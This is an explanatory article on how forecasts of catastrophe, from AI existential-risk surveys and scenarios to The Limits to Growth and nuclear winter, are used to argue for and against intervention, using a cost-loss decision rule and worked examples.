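# How forecasts of catastrophe are used to argue for and against intervention

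## What does a forecast of catastrophe tell a decision-maker, and what does it leave out?

A catastrophic-risk forecast is a stated probability, date, model projection or scenario for an event that would kill or disempower a large part of humanity. People have made such forecasts about nuclear war, exhausted resources, engineered pandemics and, more recently, artificial intelligence. Many concern existential risk, which is the risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of most of humanity's future potential. P(doom) is an informal name for one person's probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. People who give a p(doom) define the catastrophe differently and often leave out the time span. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites a statement in which Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put the risk of extinction at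 about 50% without naming a period.

People use forecasts of catastrophe to argue both for and against intervention, meaning any deliberate step to lower a risk, such as research funding, regulation, a treaty or a pause in development. Sometimes both sides cite the same numbers. Two people can agree on a one-in-ten chance of disaster and want opposite things from their government without either making a logical error, because a decision also requires inputs that the forecast does not contain. People supply different inputs, often without saying so.

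### Four kinds of forecast

Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023 and asked, among other things, how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the species. The 1,321 people who answered this wording gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) notes that individual answers ranged from 0% to 100%.

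A forecasting tournament brings forecasters together to state probabilities, argue and revise. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 mixed experts with superforecasters, people with a proven record of accuracy on short-range questions. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) report in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, published by the American research organisation RAND, that the two groups still disagreed substantially about AI after months of structured deliberation. The study discloses that language models did the primary drafting, while human researchers directed the work, checked the facts and revised the text. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive or economically valuable work, though definitions vary between forecasts.

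Readers can inspect the assumptions behind a quantitative model's forecast. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 Biological Anchors model projects when the computing power available for AI will match benchmarks such as the capacity of the human brain, and it gave a median date for AGI of around 2050. Sarma and colleagues point out that modest changes to the biological estimates can move that date by decades. The model also forecasts only when AGI will arrive, so using it to forecast catastrophe requires a separate estimate of the probability that AGI would cause one.

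A scenario describes a course of events, with or without a probability attached. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, traces a path from the AI of its day through automated AI research to very rapid gains in capability. Kokotajlo and Lifland explain in a footnote that the scenario roughly shows their mode, the course they consider most likely, and that their median date for AGI is somewhat later. Other scenarios are not presented as the most likely. The five in the Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* range from a new "AI winter" to an intelligence explosion. The centre chose them partly to provoke thought and to let officials test policies against a range of futures, so the fact that there are five does not mean each has a 20% chance.

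### Baseline projections and conditional forecasts

A baseline projection describes what will happen if nobody takes new action, while a conditional forecast describes what will happen if somebody takes a stated action or a stated event occurs. Public statements about AI often fail to distinguish the two. In their question to researchers, Grace and colleagues did not specify whether to assume that governments and companies would respond to the danger, so of two respondents who answered 5%, one may have assumed a good deal of successful regulation and the other none. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* added the word "unimpeded" to its version of the question, and lists that change among the possible reasons why the audience at the event gave far higher answers. A baseline can also change because people react to it, an effect called reflexivity.

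A decision-maker needs to know the risk both with and without intervention, but some forecasts give only one of these. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put the risk of human extinction within three years at 70% if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. To use this as a case for regulation, a listener also needs his estimate of the risk with regulation, which might be 10% or 69%.

A study of biological risk provides the full set of forecasts, with and without safeguards. *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 46 experts and 22 top generalist forecasters on the yearly probability of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The same method can be applied to human extinction, a much larger event. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks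 from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median expert estimate was 0.3% with no condition attached and 1.25% if AI enables half of non-experts to synthesise influenza virus. With that AI capability but two safeguards in place, the estimate was 0.4%. The safeguards were protection of AI models against jailbreaking and a legal duty on sellers of synthetic DNA and RNA to screen customers and orders.

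Comparing the last two numbers gives an estimate of how much the safeguards would help. If AI reaches that capability, they would lower the yearly risk by about 0.85 percentage points, or roughly two-thirds. This figure is approximate because the difference between two medians need not equal the median of the experts' individual differences. Neither the 0.3% nor the 1.25% alone would have shown this effect. Forecasts can also be conditional on evidence, as well as on policy. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters recorded in advance how the results of a laboratory trial with novices would change their estimates of biological risk.

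### A rule for deciding

Meteorologists worked out the simplest rule for acting on a forecast long before anyone applied it to AI. Suppose a council must choose whether to grit its roads. Gritting costs C, and the council loses L if ice forms on ungritted roads. When the probability of ice is p, doing nothing costs p × L on average, so the council should grit whenever p is greater than C divided by L. *Weather Forecasts, Users' Economic Expenses and Decision Strategies* (Carter, 1972) credits this result to Thompson and Brier, who published it in 1955. *Decisions, decisions…!* (Palmer and Richardson) gives the example of a user whose protection costs a tenth of the loss and who should therefore act at any probability above 10%.

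In practice, the thresholds are often low. Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* collects cost-to-loss ratios from several studies: 0.125 for gritting roads in winter, 0.02 to 0.05 for orchard owners, and 0.01 to 0.12 for loading fuel onto aircraft. All these users do well to protect themselves against events that will probably not happen.

The shortcut works because grit removes the whole loss. Few measures against a catastrophe come with that guarantee, so the rule needs a separate probability for each choice. Engineers already calculate this way. *Bayesian sequential decision-making for adaptive early warning of bridge failure risk* (2026) assigns one probability of failure to the decision to issue a warning and another to the decision not to. In general terms, let p₀ be the probability of catastrophe without the intervention and p₁ the probability with it. The expected loss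 without it is p₀ × L. With it, the bill is C + p₁ × L. The intervention pays when the second sum is the smaller one, that is, when

(p₀ − p₁) × L > C.

The difference in the brackets is the risk reduction. A baseline projection supplies p₀ and nothing else.

Richardson names two assumptions behind the weather version of the rule, and both matter more for catastrophes. The first is that the consequences can be expressed as numbers, which for deaths means putting a price on small reductions in the risk of dying. The second is that the user cares only about the long-run average. Good and bad luck even out for a council that grits its roads every winter, but they can't for extinction, which happens at most once, so anyone who applies the rule to extinction has to defend expected value on some other ground.

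### Three officials and one forecast

Suppose three officials are considering a safety programme. They agree that the risk of catastrophe is 10%, that the catastrophe would cost 1,000 units and that the programme would cost 5. Adams expects it to pay for research that nobody else would do. Baker expects the developers who matter to ignore it. Clark expects it to push development towards less careful firms.

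| Official | Risk with the programme | Expected benefit | Benefit minus cost | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adams | 9% | 10 | 5 | Fund |
| Baker | 9.99% | 0.1 | −4.9 | Refuse |
| Clark | 11% | −10 | −15 | Refuse |

The gritting shortcut is to act when the probability of a loss is higher than the ratio of cost to loss. All three should fund the intervention under this shortcut, because the ratio is 0.5% and they all accept that the risk is 10%. Only Adams should fund it under the full rule.

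A better forecast of the baseline might not help them. If new evidence persuades all three that the risk is 20%, and each keeps the same view of the programme's proportional effect, Adams expects a benefit of 20, Baker 0.2 and Clark minus 20. Nobody switches sides, and Clark becomes more opposed. Baker would not support the programme under any forecast, because removing a thousandth of the risk yields at most one unit even when catastrophe is certain. Only Adams has a reason to care whether the baseline is right, since she should withdraw her support if it falls below 5%.

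These three could spend years arguing about p(doom) without touching the thing that divides them.

### How RAND would have officials use forecasts

Sarma and colleagues also argue that an official who hears that an event has a 20% chance learns little about whether any particular action would change that chance. They count this among the reasons decision-makers have made so little use of forecasts. They propose asking forecasters conditional questions, such as how different investment plans would shift AI timelines (forecasts of when AI will reach a named level of capability).

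Even with good answers, people could still disagree. The RAND study argues that people who accept identical forecasts may choose differently because they have different values, options, constraints and tolerance for risk. A government official and a venture capitalist may weigh security against innovation differently, and the head of an AI laboratory and a research funder may differ in how fast they can move. In the rule, values help determine L and C, while options and constraints determine which p₁ a decision-maker can achieve. Beliefs about rivals also affect the choice. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes an exercise on AGI in which the players who thought AGI would give a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response than the rest, one that would have bypassed the US government's usual processes.

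Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*. They require a decision-maker to show that she understands the decision and the frame in which she makes it, separately from the argument about whether a system is safe. One of their two trials used the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. They don't yet know whether their tests of understanding work on actual decision-makers.

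In the RAND study, Sarma and colleagues mainly advise using forecasts to organise scenarios instead of treating them as point estimates. Defence planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability, and agencies could plan for early AGI in the same way. The study sorts policies by how much each depends on when transformative AI arrives. Technical expertise in government and the capacity to evaluate AI systems are worth having whether it arrives in 2030 or 2050. Strict near-term safety requirements make sense only if it arrives soon, so officials who adopt such a policy should say in advance what would make them reconsider. Suggested signals include AI systems that finish multi-week software projects alone, or automation of more than half of AI research. These signals are meant to prompt a review. Sarma and colleagues warn against automatic tripwires, noting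 that AI has already passed professional examinations and exhausted benchmarks without any dramatic change in policy.

Scenario planning is useful for deciding on cheap measures but much less help with expensive ones. Hardly anyone needs a probability to justify hiring people who can test AI systems. A treaty with inspections, or a halt to training, costs enough that its supporters have to estimate how much risk it removes, and scenario planning does not produce that estimate. Choosing which plausible scenarios to prepare for also requires judging how likely they are.

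### From the forecast to action

Arguments for intervention usually skip the rule and go straight from some feature of the forecast to the conclusion. Most often that feature is the size of the loss. If everyone might die, the argument goes, almost any measure is justified. When the loss in the officials' example rises from 1,000 units to 100,000, Baker does change sides, because his expected benefit rises from 0.1 to 10. But Clark's expected harm rises from 10 to 1,000. The argument still needs the premise that the measure lowers the risk at all, and the size of the loss is no evidence for that. With stakes this high, the case for intervention can depend on whether the measure slightly lowers or slightly raises the risk, which is about the hardest thing to find evidence for.

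Irreversibility is a separate consideration, because nobody can learn from an extinction and do better next time. It favours early action if waiting would remove the chance to act and if the action is easier to undo than the catastrophe. A research grant easily meets the second condition. Regulation may not, because some of its effects are hard to reverse. Sarma and colleagues list compliance costs that entrench large incumbents and research that nobody pursues.

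The argument that we must act now because little time remains holds only if some measure would take effect before the forecast date if work started now, but not if it started later. Some leaders of AI laboratories expect AGI within one to four years. The RAND study concedes that many of the preparations it recommends may not be ready in time on that schedule, but concludes that they should begin at once. A reader who thinks they would all come too late could take the same date as a reason not to begin them.

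The precautionary principle, in its usual form, holds that a lack of full certainty about a serious harm is no excuse for putting off prevention. This is a reply to people who demand proof before acting, but it doesn't establish which action is the cautious one. Anyone who uses the principle to argue for an intervention must also assume that the intervention carries no comparable danger of its own. Clark could invoke the principle against the programme just as legitimately. Sarma and colleagues raise a related worry about the claim that preparing too little costs more than preparing too much. They argue that, taken to extremes, this claim can justify almost any level of spending, because people can cite some remote disaster in support of every extra measure.

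Carter compared the ordinary rule with a somewhat more cautious "mini-max" strategy for operators who cannot afford a run of bad losses, and who therefore generally protect themselves more often than the long-run average would justify. In five-hour forecasts of cloud ceiling at Seattle, expenses came to 10.3% of the protectable losses under the ordinary rule, 11.2% under the mini-max strategy, and 13.2% under a cruder habit of always preparing for weather one category worse than predicted. Someone who cannot survive the worst case may reasonably accept the extra expense, and in weather, at least, they can look up how large it is.

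### From the forecast to inaction

Arguments against intervention are also incomplete if they call a catastrophe "too unlikely" without giving a threshold. That threshold depends on the cost of the measure, the loss it is meant to prevent and how well it works. An orchard owner can reasonably protect his trees at a 5% chance of damage if protection costs little compared with the loss it would prevent. Even a 1% risk of catastrophe can justify an inexpensive measure that halves the risk. A measure that has no effect isn't justified even when the risk is 50%.

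Survey answers vary very widely, which supports people who say the risk is too poorly known to act on. But their case for inaction also assumes that waiting will bring better knowledge before the chance to act has gone. Sarma and colleagues doubt this, since the experts may go on disagreeing until events settle the matter. Another reply is to look for measures that would be worth taking anyway. The Federation of American Scientists' *January 2026 AGI Global Risk* (2026) describes a meeting of experts and policymakers, including Representatives Bill Foster and Ted Lieu, on "no-regrets" actions the US government could take against misuse, proliferation and loss of control. That reply covers only measures whose other benefits are enough to justify them. The effects of a measure may also be unknown, and if nobody knows whether a programme would raise or lower the risk, that is a bigger problem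 than not knowing how large the risk is without it.

The claim that "nothing would work" extends Baker's position to every available measure. Supporting it requires evidence about interventions, and a list of failed ones does not show that untried ones would also fail. In biology, the experts whom Williams and colleagues consulted thought two specific safeguards would work. Their view is also a forecast, and no trial of the safeguards supports it.

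People who say "the cure is worse than the disease" may mean that the programme would raise the risk of catastrophe, as Clark believes. Or they may mean that it would lower the risk but do more harm than the reduction is worth, for example through lost medicines or power concentrated among a few firms. Evidence that the programme lowers the risk would answer only the first objection.

Fatalists hold that catastrophe is unavoidable, which implies a probability close to 100% whatever anyone does. Nobody who accepts a 10% forecast can hold this view. Even if catastrophe were certain, an intervention might delay it or leave more survivors. A decision rule that counts only changes in probability misses these benefits, but a fatalist who argues that intervention is pointless has to rule them out.

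The last common argument against acting on a forecast is that the forecaster has an interest in making it. AI companies attract investment by suggesting that their products will soon be enormously powerful. The firms that spend most also often have the most aggressive timelines, which Sarma and colleagues give as a reason not to treat that spending as independent confirmation. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and Lifland anticipate the charge of self-interest and reply that they don't want to hype AI. Self-interest is a fair reason to give a forecast less weight, but to justify inaction, a critic must also show that it raised this particular estimate and that other evidence indicates a low risk. Without that other evidence, an official who rejects the forecast must still decide about the programme, but has no estimate of the risk.

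## How were The Limits to Growth and nuclear winter used in policy?

Two computer models of the 1970s and 1980s gave governments forecasts of catastrophe and much of the reasoning behind them. *The Limits to Growth*, a short book published in March 1972, described a world economy that outgrows its resources and then shrinks. In 1983 five American scientists argued that smoke from burning cities would darken and chill the earth after a nuclear war, an outcome they called nuclear winter. People who took these forecasts seriously disagreed widely about what governments should do, and opponents of later warnings have cited both as false alarms.

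### How World3 works

The Club of Rome, a private association of business leaders, scientists and officials, commissioned *The Limits to Growth* from a team of 17 researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows, Jørgen Randers and William Behrens wrote the book. Their model, World3, extended World2, an earlier model by their colleague Jay Forrester. World3 treats the world as a single economy and simulates population, industrial capital, food production, non-renewable resources and persistent pollution.

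Most of these are stocks, which build up or run down over time like the water in a bath. Births add people and deaths remove them, while investment adds factories and wear removes them. Both population and industry feed their own growth, because more people have more children and more factories produce more output, part of which is invested in still more factories. Other feedbacks work against growth. Food shortages and pollution raise the death rate, and pollution also damages farmland.

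In the book's "standard run", depletion of resources does most of the harm. Miners take the easiest ore first, so each further tonne needs more equipment. World3 represents this by diverting a growing share of industrial capital to extraction. Roughly,

useful output = industrial capital × other factors × (1 − share of capital used for extraction).

If the share rises from 5% to 40%, the same factories yield 37% less for every other purpose, including building new factories. Once investment is too low to replace what wears out, industrial capital shrinks. Farms in the model need fertiliser and machinery from industry, so food production falls too. Health services decline, and more people die.

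Delays keep this world from leveling off. Pollution takes years to harm people and crops. A young population keeps growing long after families become smaller, because the next generation of parents is already alive. The economy therefore keeps expanding past what it can sustain, and by the time the damage is visible, the economy has to shrink. In the team's 1974 technical version, population reaches six billion in 2000 and peaks at seven billion in 2030. Food and industrial output per person both peak in 2015.

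### Tendencies and dates

The Limits to Growth calls its runs predictions "only in the most limited sense of the word", meaning that they indicate how the system tends to behave under stated assumptions. The standard run is a baseline projection, which assumes that industrialisation continues much as before. The book also contains conditional forecasts. In one run, the world is stable when births equal deaths from 1975, investment soon does no more than replace worn-out capital, and people recycle, control pollution and restore their soil. In another, the same policies are delayed until 2000, and shortages of food and resources appear before 2100. These two runs support the book's call for early action far better than the standard run's collapse does, because they compare acting with waiting.

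Many readers took their dates from a different part of the book. Chapter 2 has a table of 19 resources that shows how long known reserves would last. Dividing the reserves by a year's use gives what the authors called the static index, s. If use grows at a rate r every year, the reserves run out sooner, after

ln(1 + r × s) ÷ r years.

The Limits to Growth calculated that chromium reserves, which had a static index of 420 years, would last 95 years if consumption grew by 2.6% a year. It repeated the calculation with reserves five times as large.

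| Resource | Years with growing use | Years with growing use and five times the reserves | Years at constant use | Growth in use per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | 9 | 29 | 11 | 4.1% |
| Petroleum | 20 | 50 | 31 | 3.9% |
| Lead | 21 | 64 | 26 | 2.0% |
| Iron | 93 | 173 | 240 | 1.8% |
| Chromium | 95 | 154 | 420 | 2.6% |

The table shows how little even huge discoveries help when use grows exponentially. But anyone could add the table's years of supply under growing use to 1972 and conclude that gold would run out in 1981 and oil in 1992. Environmental groups did this to argue for conservation, and sceptics did it to show that the book was wrong. World3 uses one abstract stock of resources instead of these figures. Ugo Bardi, who published a history of the book in 2011, observed that The Limits to Growth never offered the table as predictions, but that the table held the only concrete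 numbers about real resources. By the 1990s critics commonly claimed that the book had forecast collapse by 2000, which it had not.

The Limits to Growth was itself partly to blame. Its introduction states that if growth trends continue unchanged, the world will reach its limits within a hundred years, and that the "most probable result" will be a sudden and uncontrollable decline. "Tendencies" understates this, because it is a forecast with a condition, a deadline and a rough probability. But plentiful gold in 1981 doesn't refute that forecast.

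### The economists' objections

Within a month of publication, Peter Passell, Marc Roberts and Leonard Ross called *The Limits to Growth* a case of "Garbage In, Garbage Out" in the *New York Times*. They complained that it gave technology too little credit and that every simulation ended in collapse, although some runs stabilised.

The economist William Nordhaus, who later won a Nobel prize for his work on climate change, criticized Forrester's World2 model in *World Dynamics: Measurement Without Data* (1973). He objected that Forrester had hardly any data behind his equations and had left out prices and technical progress, and he showed how sensitive the results were to such choices. Forrester and two colleagues replied that Nordhaus had misread the equations by comparing the effect of one factor alone with statistics that mixed the effects of many.

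Rising prices change what people do when a resource becomes scarce. If copper gets expensive, buyers use less of it, scrap dealers recover more, miners look for new deposits and engineers try other materials. In World3, scarcity makes extraction more costly, but demand for resources depends on industrial output per person, so high prices don't lead anyone in the model to use less. Julian Simon, an economist at the University of Illinois, went further and denied that resources are a fixed quantity. He noted that Europeans had worried since the 1500s about running out of timber for ships, and then shipbuilders switched to iron and steel.

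Allen Kneese and a colleague from the research institute Resources for the Future told Congress in 1973 that in all the model runs in The Limits to Growth, population, capital and pollution grow exponentially, while technologies that expand resources or control pollution advance in separate steps, if at all. Even so, they thought there might be firm long-term limits on carbon dioxide emissions. A group at the University of Sussex found that the results depended heavily on a few assumptions, which it judged too pessimistic.

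The MIT team answered that the Sussex critics were applying "micro reasoning to macro problems", had no model of their own, and hadn't specified which inventions and social changes would let growth continue. The critics didn't need a rival model to show that a result depended on a doubtful assumption. But "technology will arrive in time" is also an assumption, and the team was entitled to ask what supported it. Donella Meadows later admitted that some of the numbers in World3 were "pure guesses", but she stood by its feedback structure and its general conclusion that the world economy was unstable.

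The Limits to Growth model pools all non-renewable resources into a single stock, so any of them can replace any other at no cost. This made it more optimistic about substitution than its critics acknowledged. Vaclav Smil, a Czech-Canadian scientist, thought the pooling made the exercise meaningless, since oil has good substitutes and phosphate rock has none.

### Fifty years of data

In 2008 Graham Turner, of Australia's national research agency, compared the standard run with data for 1970 to 2000 and found a good match for nearly every output. Supporters of the book have relied on his finding ever since. It supports the book less than it appears to, because the data end before the standard run turns downwards, and a model that predicted endless growth could have matched much of the same data.

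Gaya Herrington, then at the accounting firm KPMG, addressed this problem in a 2020 study. She compared data with several World3 scenarios and noted that in many cases the scenarios hardly diverge until about 2020. Where they had diverged, the data most often fell closest to two of them. In one, resources are more plentiful than in the standard run and pollution causes a collapse. In the other, rapid technical progress prevents a collapse. Growth stops in both, but they have very different implications for policy, and the data did not yet show which fit better.

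Arjuna Nebel and colleagues refitted the model's parameters in 2023, using data up to 2022. The new version still shows overshoot and decline, with most peaks higher and a few years later. Refitting improves the numbers but doesn't change most of the model's structure, which is what the economists dispute. The original team's forecast of world population in 2000 was almost exact. Population then passed seven billion in 2011 and eight billion in 2022, which is already above the peak that the 1974 version projected for 2030.

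### What people wanted done about it

*The Limits to Growth* argued that governments should bring growth to a planned end. Sicco Mansholt, a vice-president of the European Commission, took up the idea before the book was published. In a letter of February 1972, he cited the MIT research behind it and urged the Commission to plan for an economy that no longer aimed at maximum growth. The Commission did not adopt his plan.

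Henry Wallich, another Yale economist, agreed with The Limits to Growth that growth could not go on indefinitely, but he opposed intervention. He expected growth to end naturally, and thought that stopping it early would condemn billions of people to permanent poverty and cut off the technology needed to solve the problems described in the book.

A group of Latin American scientists at the Bariloche Foundation in Argentina drew a third conclusion. They argued that the catastrophe had already happened for the two-thirds of humanity who were poor, and that its causes were political. They built their own model, published in English in 1976, to find the fastest way to raise life expectancy by meeting basic needs. In their model, population growth slows when living conditions improve. They proposed redistribution, with slower growth in rich countries and independent development in poor ones. The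 Club of Rome had sponsored the work, but many of its members found the proposals too radical.

Part of this disagreement goes back to how the MIT team built World3. Peter Taylor and Frederick Buttel pointed out that Forrester had first developed the method for companies, where a manager can step in and correct a harmful cycle. World3 has no manager and no separate countries or classes. Readers who accepted its picture of the problem were therefore left with only two remedies, persuading everybody to change or giving some agency the power to direct the whole. By contrast, Turner thought by 2014 that preparing for collapse could be more important than trying to avoid it.

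Opponents have also used the book against later warnings. The Danish writer Bjørn Lomborg's *Environmental Alarmism, Then and Now* (2012) presented the book's failed forecasts as a lesson about environmental alarm in general. This argument assumes that the book made the forecasts its critics attribute to it, and that later warnings rest on similar reasoning. Critics are largely wrong about the dates the book forecast. The second assumption has to be shown case by case, since a misleading table of metal reserves doesn't make a climate model wrong.

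It is hard to establish how much *The Limits to Growth* changed policy. It sold some 30 million copies, but sales don't measure influence on policy. Roger-Maurice Bonnet and Lodewijk Woltjer later credited it with making governments much more willing to consider measures such as the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limits the chemicals that destroy ozone. They may be right, but governments had separate evidence about ozone. Matthew Simmons, who first read the book in 2000, thought the world had wasted 30 years ignoring it. *Limits to Growth: The 30-Year Update* complained in 2004 of futile debates and "halfhearted" responses. A retrospective published in 1978 concluded that optimism had already prevailed with the public and that scientific arguments had played only a small part.

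The Bariloche model may have influenced policy more. According to accounts of its history, it influenced the International Labour Organization's "basic needs" policy and, less directly, the methods behind the United Nations' Human Development Index. One of those accounts is by Hugo Scolnik, who helped build the model.

### How the nuclear winter model works

Paul Crutzen and John Birks first proposed the idea of nuclear winter in the journal *Ambio* in 1982, according to Resources' *Thoughts on Nuclear Winter*. The journal had asked Crutzen for an article about damage to the ozone layer, and he and Birks went on to estimate the smoke from burning forests. The model used to study nuclear winter came from work on volcanoes. Brian Toon and James Pollack of NASA had calculated how much dust from large eruptions should cool the earth, usually by a fraction of a degree, and Sagan (1983), in *Nuclear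 Winter*, reported that the results agreed well with measurements. Toon, Pollack and the astronomer Carl Sagan then worked with Richard Turco, a specialist in the effects of nuclear weapons, and Thomas Ackerman to publish *Nuclear winter* (1983) in *Science*. Scientists know the paper as TTAPS, after the authors' initials.

The calculation's main case is an imagined war in which the two sides explode 5,000 megatons, a fifth of it on urban or industrial targets. To estimate the smoke, *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe* (Sagan, 1983) assumes that fires burn 12,000 square kilometres of inner cities, consuming 10 grams of material per square centimetre, and that 1.1% of this material rises as smoke. It also assumes that fires burn 230,000 square kilometres of suburbs, consuming 1.5 grams per square centimetre, with 3.6% rising as smoke. These figures give about 13 million tonnes of smoke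 from the inner cities and 124 million from the suburbs.

Sagan put the threshold for severe effects at about 100 million tonnes, which the urban fires alone would modestly exceed. But if both the amount of fuel and the smoky fraction were half as large, the total would be 34 million tonnes.

The smoke and dust then spread around the hemisphere and absorb sunlight, warming the upper air while the ground below grows dark and cold. This lasts until the particles fall or wash out, which the warm layer slows because air hardly mixes when it is warmer above than below. In the *Science* paper's calculations, many wars of several thousand megatons reduce light to a few per cent of normal and land temperatures to −15 to −25 °C. Even a war of only 100 megatons, all of it on city centres, produces months of frost. Turco, Toon and colleagues later summarised these results in *Climate and Smoke* as an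 average cooling of 10 to 25 °C over land, and of 30 to 35 °C deep inside the continents.

The 1983 model was one-dimensional. It tracked changes with height but not from place to place, so it had no winds to carry smoke between regions and no coasts where the sea could warm the land. Preliminary estimates suggested that moving air would reduce the cooling in the northern hemisphere by about 30%, for example from a drop of 40 °C to one of 30 °C. Sagan acknowledged the model's limits but left this correction out of his policy argument "to provide a small margin of safety". He also left out two effects that could make the cold last longer. Leaving out the correction is defensible in an argument for caution, but it doesn't produce a best estimate.

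### Sagan's case for deep cuts

Sagan presented the policy conclusions in *Foreign Affairs*, a journal that officials read. He proposed a crude threshold of 500 to 2,000 warheads, above which a war would cause the climatic catastrophe. The United States and the Soviet Union had about 18,000 strategic warheads between them, so he called for reducing arsenals to "a small percentage" of their existing size, so that no war, however it began, could cross the threshold.

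Sagan also thought that the finding should make a deliberate attack less likely. A successful first strike on missile silos would need at least 2,200 warheads, enough to freeze the attacker's own country even if the victim never fired back. A reader could use this to argue for keeping large arsenals, since they would guarantee that an attack was suicidal. But deterrence would not prevent what Sagan feared, which was a small war escalating through broken communications, panic and confusion.

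He considered technical solutions and mostly rejected them. Small, accurate warheads that burrow into the ground would start few fires, so thousands of them might explode without causing a nuclear winter. For this reason, he called them the perfect weapon for a first strike. A treaty against targeting cities would be impossible to verify, because either side could change the coordinates within an hour.

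Sagan's argument rested on the size of the potential loss. He estimated that 500 trillion people might live over the next ten million years, and so put the stakes of extinction a million times higher than those of a war that killed hundreds of millions. The biologists he quoted had written that extinction could not be excluded, without giving a probability.

Sagan and his colleagues announced their results at a public meeting in Washington, run like a press conference, almost two months before the *Science* paper appeared. According to an account in Reason's *Nuclear Winter* (1985), the coverage benefited from reporters who had returned from the American invasion of Grenada, where restrictions had left them with little to write about.

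### The Pentagon's reading

Congress ordered the Defense Department to assess the science and what it meant for nuclear weapons, arms control and civil defence. In *The Potential Effects of Nuclear War on the Climate* (Weinberger, 1985), Secretary of Defense Caspar Weinberger accepted that smoke and dust could cool the earth roughly as the scientists described, but denied that anyone could yet predict by how much, for how long or after what size of attack. He cited a study of fires outside cities, which examined 3,500 hypothetical targets one by one and found between 30 and almost 300 times less smoke than the corresponding TTAPS estimate. His advisers thought the evidence was as consistent with no lasting effect as with months of frost.

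Weinberger concluded that the danger of nuclear winter "only" strengthened the need to prevent nuclear war, and that the government's three ways of preventing it remained "fundamentally sound". These were deterrence, arms control and the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's research programme for shooting down missiles in flight. Weinberger refused to relax deterrence in the hope that fear of nuclear winter would restrain the Soviet Union, since nobody could know whether Soviet leaders believed in it. He argued that new, more accurate weapons with smaller yields would cause fewer fires, and that a freeze on new weapons would halt this progress. He kept civil defence plans unchanged because the responsible agency thought it impractical to revise them before the science improved.

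The administration was proposing to cut each side's ballistic missile warheads by about a third, to 5,000. Two arsenals of that size would still be far above Sagan's threshold, and Weinberger conceded that reductions achievable in the near term would probably not do much to limit the consequences of an all-out war. Sagan concluded that the cuts had to be much deeper, while Weinberger thought even a simple missile defence might do more than any cut the Soviet Union was likely to accept.

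Neither man could show that his measure would work. Sagan's required two hostile governments to give up about 90% or more of their strategic warheads. Weinberger's required a defence that did not exist and would have had to be extremely effective. If it stopped 90% of 5,000 warheads, 500 would get through, which Sagan reckoned was enough to cause a nuclear winter if they exploded over cities. Weinberger also treated uncertainty as a reason to postpone new measures against climatic effects, but not as a reason to doubt that programmes he already supported would reduce those effects. He acknowledged that his department had begun those programmes before anyone was studying the problem.

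Sagan made a similar complaint at a congressional hearing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sagan Clashes With Defense Official on ‘Nuclear Winter’ Study*. He said that the Pentagon had used the exercise to justify its existing policies, and that as a student paper it would have earned a D, or perhaps a C minus.

Consultants who wrote a separate study for the Pentagon were more willing to question existing plans. They warned that moving people from cities to the countryside would not necessarily improve their chances of long-term survival, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Report Warns Pentagon of Perils of a Nuclear Winter*. Their study did not represent official policy.

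### Milder winters and a long disagreement

Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider, of the US National Center for Atmospheric Research, used a three-dimensional model with winds and oceans. *Nuclear winter reappraised* (Thompson and Schneider, 1986) put the cooling closer to the change from summer to autumn, and people began to speak of "nuclear autumn". They considered the most apocalyptic conclusions of 1983 very improbable, but they did not think the danger was over, because a much smaller drop in temperature can still ruin harvests. Sagan had pointed out that a cooling of 1 °C would nearly eliminate wheat growing in Canada.

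Their result casts more doubt on the claim that a nuclear war might exterminate humanity than on the claim that it could starve countries that took no part. It also undermines the idea of a sharp threshold, on which Sagan's target for the size of arsenals depended. The general case for fewer weapons still holds, but it no longer supports a specific number.

Some commentators declared the debate over nuclear winter closed when it was not. Seitz (1986), in *The Melting of 'Nuclear Winter'*, told readers of the *Wall Street Journal* that the theory was dead and had joined the "Energy Crisis" and the "Population Bomb", failed prophecies from the same years as *The Limits to Growth*. He opened with Sagan's own remark that apocalyptic predictions require higher standards of evidence. Malone took the opposite view in *Nuclear Winter*, a letter to *The Scientist*, writing that 300 scientists from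 more than 30 countries had settled the scientific question in 1985, after three years of work.

In 2007, Alan Robock, Toon and others returned to nuclear winter and calculated that 100 Hiroshima-sized bombs in a war between India and Pakistan could cool the whole planet. In 2018, a team under Jon Reisner at Los Alamos National Laboratory simulated the fires in such a war and found far less soot reaching the stratosphere. The modern dispute centers on how much soot would get that high, because soot can stay in the stratosphere for years, while rain clears it from the lower atmosphere within days or weeks.

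Congress asked for a new assessment in its defence legislation for 2021, which led to the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025). The committee proposed four wars for others to model, with 2,000, 400, 150 and one warhead, because many earlier studies had assumed far larger arsenals than now exist. It did no modelling of its own and did not connect particular wars to particular outcomes. Some of the largest uncertainties it found were what would burn in a modern city, how the fires would spread, how high the smoke would rise and how people would behave after the war. It recommended that several groups run their models on the same inputs and compare the results, as climate scientists already do.

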